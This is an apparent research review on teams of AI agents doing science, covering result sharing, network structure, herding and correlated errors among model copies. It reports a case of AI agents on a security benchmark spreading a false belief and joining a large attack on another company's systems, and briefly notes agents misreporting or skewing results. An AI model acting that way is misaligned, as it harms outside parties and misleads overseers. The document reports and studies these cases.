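An unreported refutation has the same effect as a missing contact. Qwen3.5-9B reported 36% of its negative results, so by a rough calculation it should need up to 2.8 times as many contacts as with automatic reporting. It needed 2.0 to 2.4 times as many. Three of the four models reported negative results less often than positive ones, while GPT-6 Luna reported both equally often. False reports were rare, at about 1% or less. Telling agents to work for the team instead of themselves had little effect on how much they disclosed.

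Human scientists publish very few failures. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles. Of those that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% highlighted significant ones. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) cites evidence that much of the bias against null results comes from authors who never write them up, since they get little credit for doing so.

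Agents can write up a failure in seconds, and some do so without much prompting. In Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, agents tagged their forum posts WIN or FAIL from the first hour. For agents that don't report their failures, the simplest remedy is to have the software send every result automatically. This works only within one organisation. As *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, an institution that reveals a costly failure gets nothing in return, while its rivals learn from it.

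A small experiment suggests that records of failures can be more useful than records of successes. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, had agents simulate interacting waves. After each attempt, a separate agent wrote a short record for a shared bank. On three new problems, agents without the bank solved none, agents that saw only the successes solved one, and agents that saw only the failures solved all three. But some of the failure records also named a setting that worked, so they contained more than negative results. Three problems are also too few to measure the difference.

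### When a failed test can be wrong

In Zheng and colleagues' model, a refutation never rules out the right hypothesis, so sharing can't lock the group into an error. In Zollman's model it can, because an unlucky batch of results can convince all the doctors that the better treatment is worse.

Even a low error rate can make shared refutations dangerous. Suppose the right answer has four components, the group tests each ten times, and each test wrongly refutes a true component 5% of the time. If the whole group drops a component after a single refutation, it has an 87% chance of losing part of the right answer (1 − 0.95^40). If agents repeat every test that refutes a component and report the refutation only if the second test also refutes it, the chance falls to about 10%, provided the errors are independent.

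Debugging a reproducible software fault and doing mathematics with a proof checker both resemble Zheng and colleagues' model. A confirmed counterexample to a lemma rules out every proof that relies on it, and agents can safely share it with everyone who might use that lemma. Medicine and much of biology are closer to Zollman's model. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) notes that data in these fields are often noisy and biased, which makes it hard to tell a discovery from chance. A search for the best combination of drugs is factorizable, since each drug appears in many combinations, but a disappointing trial doesn't rule out a drug. Agents working on such a problem should share their data instead of their conclusions.

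Machine learning is closer to the second kind of research, though it can look like the first. A benchmark may measure a program's accuracy exactly, but researchers usually want to know whether the idea behind the program is good. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had AI agents write many programs for the same ideas. The accuracy of programs that faithfully carried out one idea typically varied by about one percentage point. When agents wrote new programs for the most promising ideas, the average gain over the baseline was only 0.10 to 0.35 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a program based on an idea with an average gain of 0.35 points would score below the baseline more than a third of the time.

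A FAIL tag on such a program could turn other agents away from a useful idea. It is unclear how often this would matter, because Ning and colleagues found that judging ideas by five programs instead of one did not detectably improve the choice. A simple precaution is to record whether the implementation, the method or the hypothesis failed, as Wang's records do. Agents can then see that an idea is still worth trying if only its implementation was faulty.

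## Communicating teams of AI agents compared with independent ones

A developer running five agents can let them share results, or run them separately and keep the best answer. Independent runs are hard to beat when a verifier can pick out the best one. If a single run succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). A team of five that shares results and succeeds 50% of the time is far better than one agent but worse than five independent ones.

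A fair test also has to give both groups the same resources. Experimenters may measure these by things such as time per agent, number of experiments, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes), and groups that are equal on one measure can differ greatly on another.

### A shared log with a rule for copying

Park and colleagues ran the most direct test. All the agents in a team use the same model and prompt, and they have no assigned roles. Each agent claims a numbered slot, writes down its planned approach and reads what the others have claimed. If two agents plan the same approach, the one in the higher-numbered slot must choose another. After that, the agents add their findings, failures and scores to files that the whole team can read.

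The prompt also limits copying. An agent may adopt a teammate's approach only if that approach clearly beats its own on a measured and reproduced result, if its own is blocked, or if the run is nearly over, and it must still keep one real difference, such as a parameter. After three attempts without improvement, it must switch to a structurally different approach. The team is therefore a complete network with added stubbornness and variety. The software enforces only the slots, so the rest depends on the agents following instructions.

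Park and colleagues first tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying the controls. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and played 25 games. Each agent had the same number of moves whether it played in a team or alone.

| Group | Share of games solved |
|---|---|
| Best of 3 independent agents | 1.4% |
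| Team of 3 | 4.6% |
| Best of 5 independent agents | 2.2% |
| Team of 5 | 8.0% |
| Best of 33 independent agents | 8.1% |

Two games account for about 86% of the gain from 2.2% to 8.0%. On LP85, no single agent succeeded in 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. On FT09, the success rate rose from 40% for the best of five to 100% for teams. Teams of five never finished 21 of the 25 games, although they usually got further than independent agents.

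The comparison with 33 agents is also inexact, because single agents solved only two games besides FT09, each once in 64 attempts. One more success on either game would have lowered the figure from 33 to about 26.

Teams of five wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, so a fairer comparison would be with about ten independent agents. Based on the published success rates, the best of ten would solve about 3.9% of games. Sharing therefore roughly doubled the success rate for about the same number of tokens.

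Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a strong model, and Park and colleagues note that newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra now solve ARC-AGI-3 easily. They chose a weaker model because a team can't improve on single agents that already solve the benchmark.

### Research problems that last for days

The second task was to write a program that packs irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the average share of the rectangle that the shapes fill. Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so both sides had 60 agents. The best team scored 0.945 and the best single agent 0.883, against a previous record of 0.894. The teams had a slight handicap because each team's three agents shared two processor cores, the same number that each single agent had to itself.

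The winning team's log shows how the agents built on each other's work. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched as many others as possible, but its program was too slow to improve the score. A second agent read the proposal, wrote a faster program from scratch and raised the score above 0.90. A third extended the rule so that touching the walls of the box also counted.

These scores are the best of many runs, so they show what a team can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. Other teams thought of the same search but never made it fast enough. There is less evidence from longer runs. In 72-hour runs, Park and colleagues compared 12 single agents with only two teams of four for each model. The best team scored 0.922 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.910 with Sonnet, against 0.893 and 0.891 for the best single agents.

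In the third task, agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461.

The four teammates began with different designs. When one produced a good result, the other three adopted its design within ten minutes. Zollman warned about this kind of rapid agreement, but here it led to a record. Nobody can tell whether one of the abandoned designs would have done even better. The team did keep some variety afterwards. One agent's version had fallen slightly behind, at 1,993 bytes against 1,970, but the agent kept it and combined it with a teammate's improvement, which led to the final result.

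### Verified progress sharing

Park and colleagues explain these gains by what they call verified progress sharing, the process in the earlier example of two agents who passed on each confirmed step. For any number of agents and steps:

time for independent runs = minimum over agents of (sum of that agent's times for all steps)

time for a team = sum over steps of (minimum time of any agent for that step)

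The second is never longer than the first if the agents keep searching independently after each exchange. Park and colleagues also consider herding, in which agents duplicate one another's searches after sharing. In their model, the time to find each step is random, and the expected remaining wait stays the same however long an agent has already searched. If one agent needs a day per step on average, five agents take the following times.

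| How the five agents work | Task with one step | Task with ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 days | 6.6 days |
| Sharing, with five different searches | 0.2 days | 2 days |
| Sharing, with only two different searches | 0.5 days | 5 days |
| Sharing, all on the same search | 1 day | 10 days |

With ten steps, sharing helps even if the team runs only two different searches, but it hurts if every agent runs the same one. With one step, the agents have no progress to pass on, so sharing can only reduce variety.

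A task with many steps behaves like a one-step task if agents can't tell whether a step has succeeded. Park and colleagues use this to interpret their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks that the official grader scores only after the agents have finished. Some tasks come with tests the agents can run, but these can mislead. In one task, the agents must compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the available test checks only that the answer is an eigenvalue, not that it is the largest.

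Single agents solved 52.5% of the tasks, teams of two solved 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The gap between the teams and the independent pairs is about one and a half tasks, and there were only two team runs, so the difference is not evidence that sharing did harm. The independent pairs also had two chances to pass the grader, while each team submitted one answer.

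### The cost of coordination

Reading messages, claiming approaches and avoiding collisions take effort that could go into the task. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. On the digit task, the team was behind for about the first hour.

A team with too few moves may never make up for this disadvantage. For LP85 and one other game, Park and colleagues gave each of five teammates a fifth of the usual moves, so the team had the same total as one agent. The teams never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of the other game, and did worse than a single agent. Each agent probably ran out of moves before it learned anything useful to tell the others. But a single agent with five times the usual moves also did worse than a team whose agents each had the usual number, and it solved LP85 at most 10% of the time.

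Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, split a single budget among the agents in each team. The paper is the published version of the study in which teams did much worse than a single agent on planning tasks with a strict order. One such task, from Minecraft, takes a single agent three moves: look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two jobs only added messages.

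Kim and colleagues' results provide little evidence about how well independent runs work when the best answer is selected, because their "independent" teams joined all the agents' outputs together without a vote or a check for the best one. These teams did 35% worse than a single agent at finding information on the web, while teams that discussed their findings did 9% better. An aggregator that could recognise the best answer might have narrowed or reversed that gap.

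*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of improving a small language model's training program. In one, three agents proposed changes separately, and a coordinator then tried to merge any that worked. In the other, three specialists edited one program in turn and discussed it before each test. Over 50 rounds of five-minute training runs, the separate agents found seven improvements, while the specialists found three.

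However, the separate agents could test up to four programs per round, while the specialists normally tested one. If the separate agents used all their tests, they found one improvement per 29 tests, compared with one per 17 for the specialists. The specialists' programs crashed more often, because each agent's edits had to fit with everyone else's. Comparing the two groups isn't a clean test of sharing, since all the agents read a common file of earlier successes and failures.

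### How capable the agents already are

A team has less to gain on tasks that one agent can usually do alone. If a single agent succeeds 90% of the time, a team can add at most ten percentage points, while the overhead of communicating stays the same. Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Using this threshold, they correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the cases they used to check it. They call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

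It doesn't transfer to every kind of work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that in customer service tests, a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability. A customer reveals information one reply at a time, so a team can't divide the work in advance. Only two of the test conditions were clearly below 45%, so the tests are weak evidence about less capable agents.

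Park and colleagues' results fit the rule loosely. Sharing helped most on games that single agents almost never finished, and didn't help on Terminal-Bench, where single agents succeeded more than half the time. But a low success rate isn't enough on its own, as the teams with a fifth of the moves showed. The tasks on which teamwork helps will probably change as models improve, so the useful comparison for a developer is on problems that the current model can't solve alone.

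### Sharing under different rules

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested which features of an AI research team matter by removing them one at a time while keeping the number of experiments the same. In the full system, three agents analyse results and propose experiments, and six run them. The agents criticise one another's proposals on a forum, keep a list of dead ends and form new teams when progress stops. In the version with independent agents, no agent could see another's results.

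| Task and measure | Independent agents | Sharing without comments | Sharing with fixed teams | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's heart risk (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| Modelling communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.873 |
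| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |

The full system beat independent agents on all four tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that isolated agents duplicate one another's work or settle on solutions that don't fit together. On the language-model task, which started from a score of 0.998, the independent agents still improved the score nearly three quarters as much as the full system did.

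Sharing looks less favourable in the middle columns. Independent agents did better than both reduced teams on the heart-risk task, and better than the team that could not comment on the blood-protein task. How agents share may therefore matter as much as whether they do. The differences are only suggestive, because Gao and colleagues report one score for each version without a margin of error. They also did not equalise token use across versions, and the full system uses many tokens on discussion.

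### Choosing the final answer

The experiment least favourable to sharing gave agents no scores. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the formula behind a set of scientific data. Each agent saw five rows of data, its own earlier answers and whatever the other agents in its group were allowed to show it. Every group had 50 model calls per problem, or ten rounds for a group of five, but groups did not all have the same number of tokens.

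Shi and colleagues tested each final formula on data the agents had not seen. On their scale, each extra point means a tenfold smaller error, and a score of 0 is about as good as always guessing the average. On 100 problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, ten independent agents with five calls each scored 0.70 points higher than one agent with 50 calls, which is about a fivefold smaller error. Without feedback, the lone agent's best score improved by only 0.01 between its tenth and fiftieth calls.

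Communication did not clearly add to this. Five agents in a ring scored 0.33 lower than five independent agents, so their errors were about twice as large. Agents in a complete network scored 0.10 higher than independent ones (95% confidence interval −0.08 to +0.34), so it is unclear whether complete sharing helped or did harm.

The ring's poor result is weak evidence against sparse networks, because its agents also took turns. Each read the latest answer of the agent before it and then passed on its own, while agents in the complete network all answered from the previous round's messages. This made the ring close to one long chain of revisions. It typically produced two different kinds of formula per problem, the same as a lone agent, while the complete network produced seven and independent agents between eight and nine.

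For these results, Shi and colleagues looked at all the formulas a group had written and selected the one that best fit the full training data. They then applied other selection rules to the same formulas.

| Rule for choosing the final formula | Complete network compared with independent agents |
|---|---|
| Best fit, from all rounds | +0.10 |
| Best fit, from the last round only | −0.75 |
| Most common formula in the last round | −0.78 |
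| Most common formula in all rounds | −0.59 |
| Last formula anyone wrote | +1.22 |

The agents' work was identical in every row. Suppose a connected team finds a good formula in round three and then drops it for a worse one that everybody likes. A search of only the last round will miss the good formula, which a search of all rounds would recover. Five independent agents are less likely to have all dropped the same formula. The complete network does better in the last row, perhaps because that row counts only one of the five independent agents' answers.

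This account is plausible but unproven. In 46 of the 100 problems, a single kind of formula made up at least 80% of the complete network's answers, which never happened with independent agents. But Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of a group's formulas and its score. The averages also depend heavily on a few large failures. On the typical problem, choosing from the last round worsened the complete network's result by less than 0.01. The last row is especially uncertain, with an interval from 0.11 to 3.12.

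Even ten independent agents beat guessing the average on only 38 of the 100 problems. In a test of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 41 problems, the ring again did worse than independent agents, and the result for the complete network was again inconclusive.

A developer can easily avoid part of this problem by keeping every answer and applying the verifier to all of them at the end. The group then keeps a good answer even if the agents abandon it, but still loses whatever they could have built on it.

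### Why the experiments disagree

The studies made different things equal, and some of them never tested independent runs in the usual sense.

| Study | Equal for both sides | Main difference between them | Result of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Time or moves per agent | Teams used more tokens on ARC-AGI-3 | Better on three tasks, no gain on Terminal-Bench |
| Gao and colleagues | Number of experiments | Tokens not matched | Better on all four tasks |
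| Shi and colleagues | Number of model calls | Order of updates, tokens | Ring worse, complete network unresolved |
| Kim and colleagues | Total steps for the whole team | Independent outputs joined, not selected | Depends on the task |
| Shen and colleagues | Rounds and training time per test | Number of tests | No fully independent group |

Access to a verifier during the work explains much of the pattern. Park's and Gao's agents could measure another agent's result before building on it, while Shi's could only read an opinion about a formula. The studies also allowed very different amounts of work, from ten short answers per agent to 96 hours of work. Park's prompt and Gao's forum gave agents reasons not to copy one another too soon, while nothing in Shi's setup did. The largest gains came on problems that a single agent could rarely solve.

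This is an inference from studies that differ in many ways at once. Park and colleagues varied the budget separately and confirmed that it matters, but nobody has taken a task on which sharing works and removed only the verifier, or only the rule against early copying.

### Groups of up to 128 agents

More communication partners can also bring more conflicting evidence. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag, and groups of 4 to 128 agents talked in pairs to identify the country. Groups of 16 were the most accurate. Tanaka leads the NTT Research laboratory that ran the test. In a summary for NTT Research, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw warns that the best group size is specific to the task, the model and how the agents communicated.

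A piece of the French flag that shows only white and red could also come from Peru's. In a small group, perhaps no agent holds a piece that identifies the flag, and everyone may agree on the wrong country. In a large group, some agents almost certainly hold pieces that point to France while others hold pieces that seem to point to Peru, and neither side persuades the other. Larger groups therefore agreed on a wrong answer less often, but split more often.

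Discussion still made the agents' answers more accurate on average than their first guesses. The decline beyond 16 agents shows that a bigger group can do worse than a smaller one, not that agents would have done better alone. The agents also couldn't look at more of the flag, so they couldn't settle disagreements by experiment.

### Has anyone found a Zollman effect among AI agents?

To demonstrate the Zollman effect, an experiment would have to show that agents who share more results end up with a worse answer more often than agents who share fewer. It would also have to show that the agents who shared more stopped testing the better option too soon, and that more time would not have corrected the mistake. No study so far shows all three.

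Shi and colleagues' complete network comes closest to showing the Zollman effect. Its answers in the last round were worse on average than those of independent agents, even though its agents had written competitive ones earlier. But the agents ran no experiments, so they could not have stopped producing evidence, and ten rounds are too few to show that the mistake would last. When the answer selected was the best fit from the last round, the ring did better on average than the complete network (0.39 points below independent agents, compared with 0.75), as in Zollman's simulations, but it did worse when the best fit was selected from all rounds.

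In another warning sign, Shen and colleagues' separate agents kept narrowing the same layers inside the model round after round, from the standard four times the model's basic width down to 0.75 times, and neglected other changes. They did this even though they proposed their changes separately and shared only the record of past results. There was no comparison group without that record, so it is unclear whether sharing it caused the fixation or the agents would have done the same without it.

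Other studies also found groups that agreed on something false, but did not show that dense connections were the cause. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports simulations of up to 10,000 agents, based on how eight language models change their credences. With four of the models, the population confidently adopted false claims, and the network's connectivity did not explain the outcome. In He and colleagues' search game, every agent had the same number of neighbours, so the game could not test the effect of density.

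Pavlova and Tanaka describe a false belief that spread outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a few OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark inferred from a research paper that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. No such check existed, but the belief spread through the agents' message board and helped motivate a large attack on another company's systems. Sharing did harm here, but the agents shared an untested claim rather than misleading results, so the case is closer to an information cascade.

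The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the effect is absent. In Zollman's simulations with ten agents, the complete network failed about 11% of the time and the ring about 3%. An experiment would need about 160 runs on each network to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Park and colleagues had 20 team runs per game on ARC-AGI-3, and two per model in the 72-hour packing test.

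## What changes when the researchers are copies of one model

Each of Zollman's doctors starts with her own randomly chosen credence and gets results from her patients that vary by chance. Copies of one AI model may not differ in these ways. They have learned from the same training data, so they tend to start with the same opinions and make the same mistakes.

A large group is much more likely to overlook the better treatment if all its members start with the same opinion. If ten doctors' starting credences are drawn independently at random, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that all ten fall below one half, so that nobody ever tries the better treatment. If a single random draw sets the credence of all ten, the chance is one half, and it is still one half for a million copies of a model, however a developer links them.

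A sparse network can still help copies that start out slightly favouring the better treatment. Each copy sees different results, so their credences drift apart, and some may keep testing it while others give up. Cutting links preserves these differences, but it can't give the copies different opinions to begin with.

### The effective number of researchers

Statisticians have a standard way to count how many independent opinions a group of similar ones is worth. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity, each agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then:

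variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For a million agents with ρ = 0.01, the effective number is 1,000,000 / 10,001, or about 100. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) explains for panels of AI judges, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members a group has.

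| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 99 | 5,000 | 9,901 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The formula describes the precision of an average, but *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that it does not limit every benefit of adding agents. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. In 1% of cases all the agents give the same shared answer, and otherwise they answer independently, so ρ is 0.01. A majority vote of a million such agents is right 99.6% of the time, while a vote of 100 fully independent agents is right about 98% of the time. The extra agents help in the 99% of cases where the answers are independent, and make no difference in the rest.

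### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

When copies of one model run separate experiments, the random errors in their results are still independent. If two copies give the same drug to different patients, the patients' responses don't depend on which copy ran the trial. So the earlier calculations of how sampling noise shrinks with more trials still apply.

Mistakes of judgement are different because copies can share them, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. With Zollman's success rates of 50% and 50.1% and 1,000 patients per batch, chance typically moves a batch's result by 1.6 percentage points. Suppose every copy writes the same slightly faulty program to count the cures, which shifts all their results together by 0.16 points. This makes ρ about 0.01. When a million agents average their results, the sampling error shrinks to 0.0016 points, but the shared error is still 0.16,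 which is larger than the 0.1-point difference they are trying to detect. Publishing all the data doesn't help unless somebody analyses it with a different program.

A shared bias about what to test can be harder to discover, because if every copy considers a theory unpromising, none of them runs the experiment that would show otherwise.

Copies of one model can give highly correlated answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the same questions. Before the copies communicated, their agreement was about 0.97 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on maths problems with free numerical answers, on a scale where 1 means they always give the same answer. These figures overstate how much the copies' errors overlap, since copies that are all correct also agree, but they show that 30 copies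 may supply very few different answers.

### Choosing the same starting point

In the clearest example from a research project, four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours to train a small language model in six abilities, including mathematics and coding. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, report that all four chose the same main source of training data within the first hour. That source supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. The agents could read one another's files from the start, so they may have influenced each other a little, but they exchanged no notes or trained models until almost 16 hours into the run.

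The agents looked at 43 of the project's 447 available datasets, used 27, and never ran a controlled comparison of their main source with another. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's models depended on the same data and trained a new model on other sources. The new model scored about 55 when the team's best scored about 62, and the agent dropped it. A second attempt with different data also ended after one round of experiments. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining variants of one model.

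These attempts ended because a new model, after one round of work, scored lower than one that four agents had been improving for more than a day. That lower score is weak evidence of how good the new model could have become. Despite the narrow search, the project's final model scored 67.3, roughly matching the 66.5 of the developer's own instruction-following version, although two of the developer's reasoning models scored 73.3 and 80.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the early choice of data helps explain why progress slowed after the first day. They ran only one such campaign, so nobody knows whether a more varied team would have done better.

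The five-agent teams that worked on bad behaviour in language models had the same tendency. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that 98% of the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95% of the methods for reducing power-seeking belonged to one family of training techniques. They attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. On two other problems, however, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better.

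Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives more everyday examples. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. When a group had to build "something impressive", over half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

### What communication adds

Bertalanič and Fortuna offer a simple model of how talking makes copies more alike. In each round, an agent with a minority answer has a chance *a* of adopting the majority answer from each contact who holds it. If most agents already agree, then approximately:

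agreement afterwards = 1 − (1 − initial agreement) × (1 − a)^(contacts × rounds)

Cutting every link keeps agreement at its initial level but cannot lower it further. If agreement starts at 0.97, complete isolation prevents a rise of at most 0.03. In this model, the effect of contacts depends only on their number multiplied by the number of rounds, so one contact for twelve rounds has the same effect as four contacts for three. A sparse network therefore becomes as uniform as a dense one, but takes longer. Their experiments roughly fitted this prediction, though less well when the agents talked for only one round.

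Groups of agents have more variety to lose on open-ended tasks. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals on 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the four extra agents raised the total only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups whose members first wrote down ideas independently started with more variety than groups that began by talking.

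These agents proposed research but didn't carry it out, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the lost ideas were any good. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) used eleven optimisation tasks with a verifier. After agents read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 in one round. Sharing solutions harmed teams that combined Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini but helped teams of copies. Compared with working independently, passing a solution along a chain of agents lowered the mixed teams' scores by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised the same-model teams' scores by 0.051.

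These effects are small, but they count against a simple argument for isolating copies. Communication can reduce the variety of approaches in a mixed team, but copies that would all have tried the same approach anyway have little variety to lose, and they can still correct one another's mistakes. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum from one of their teams, its score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although they ran each version only once.

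Discussion can also make agents too confident in what they already share. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four reviewers assess a program for security, correctness, efficiency and readability over five rounds, while another agent revised it. They looked for three trends in the reviewers' scores:

- conformity, when the scores become less spread out
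- polarization, when the average moves towards either end of the scale
- inertia, when the average changes less from one round to the next

All three appeared, as they did when agents assessed job applicants and scientific papers. The variance of the scores typically fell by half or more. The programs improved, with up to 50% fewer security flaws overall, so the drop in variance could simply mean that the reviewers were learning from each other. But some kinds of flaw became more common among the programs the reviewers approved, including code that lets an attacker send a website's visitors to another address. Several models had the same blind spots, so companies using different models could end up with the same weaknesses in their software.

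### Scientists who consult the same AI

A group whose members differ can still become uniform if they all take advice from one source. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) adds such a source, an AI, to Lazer and Friedman's model of agents searching a rugged landscape. Each of the 100 scientists in the model has a solution with 20 components, and the AI can advise on the last four.

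A non-personalised AI recommends the four settings used by a top-performing scientist. A personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of those four settings, keeping the other 16 components of the advised scientist's solution unchanged, and recommends whichever works best. Scientists adopt the advice only if it improves their solution. They consult the AI instead of copying a colleague in one version of the model, and instead of exploring on their own in the other.

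When the AI replaced copying, the non-personalised version helped at first, but the scientists' solutions quickly became alike and the community settled on a poor one. When the AI replaced exploration, the non-personalised version always did worst. Four settings that suit one solution often don't suit another, so in later rounds scientists usually rejected the advice and wasted their turn.

Personalised advice worked best when scientists asked for it rarely. The version where advice replaces exploration shows most clearly why it fails when they ask often. Scientists copy a colleague in 25% of rounds and, without an AI, explore on their own in the other 75%. If they consult the AI in three quarters of those other rounds, they explore on their own in only 19% of all rounds. Once a scientist has the best combination of the last four settings, asking again gains nothing until another component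 changes.

A community in which only half the scientists had the personalised AI avoided most of this loss. It beat every other community when queries were frequent, because members without the AI kept exploring and members with it supplied quick early gains. On a more rugged landscape, though, frequent use of the personalised AI helped.

The result depends on the assumptions that consulting the AI takes a whole turn and that the AI always works on the same four components. But an automated researcher could ask for advice and run an experiment in the same hour. The non-personalised AI more closely resembles real systems in which every agent reads the same summary. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the same literature survey to all five members of each team.

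### Evidence that copies can differ

Copies of one model don't always work alike. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked through the problem 20 times with no memory of its earlier runs. Codex's choices of method were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

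This is good evidence against the idea that copies always follow one standard method. But Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the question and the data, so their experiment doesn't test whether copies would choose different topics or sources. And when the agents combined several survey questions into one overall measure, both got results that differed from the human teams' in the same direction.

A shared instruction could also lead agents to the same conclusion even when their methods varied. When the agents were prompted to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its numerical estimates barely changed. Twenty runs that share a biased prompt therefore don't provide twenty independent verdicts, even if they use different methods.

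Copies of one model can also diverge by chance over a long project. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight independent runs of one model on the same task from the same starting point. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained wide even after much more computing time. Small random differences early on seem to have led the runs to different approaches. A developer who kept the best of the eight would have benefited from this variation, but a team that shared its first good result might have lost the variation.

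Copies can also divide up work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum for coordinating and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Some agents came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A narrow search isn't always a handicap, either. Across Chen, Wen and Kirchner's ten problems, the breadth of methods a team tried did not correlate with its score.

### Remedies for shared bias

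Mixing models from different developers, the obvious remedy, has had limited success. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, combining three model families raised the ceiling on the effective number of agents from about 1.2 to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges from seven families were worth only about two independent ones, which by the formula implies an average error correlation of about 0.44. Ganesh and colleagues found that mixed teams still had the same kinds of blind spots.

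Different models also generate similar research ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five models and five agent designs, all instructed to propose novel ideas. They measured breadth by the average distance in meaning between two ideas in the same research area. This distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. It was 0.570 between ideas from different models, so mixing models would close at most about a third of the gap with human papers.

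Ann and colleagues found a large average benefit from mixed models, 0.188 on their scale from 0 to 1, but almost all of it came from one task, on which GPT-4o gave the same strong answer every time. Without that task, the benefit was 0.014 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A mixed team may therefore be most useful as insurance against a problem that one particular model can't solve.

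Assigning agents different viewpoints is easier but produces variety less reliably. In Chen, Tong and colleagues' experiment, groups of agents playing experts from different fields had a variety score of 4.65, compared with 8.08 for groups playing early-career researchers who worked as equals. An AI judge rated the quality of the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Further tests suggested that expertise reduced variety only when combined with a hierarchy. Ganesh and colleagues' reviewers converged even though they had different roles.

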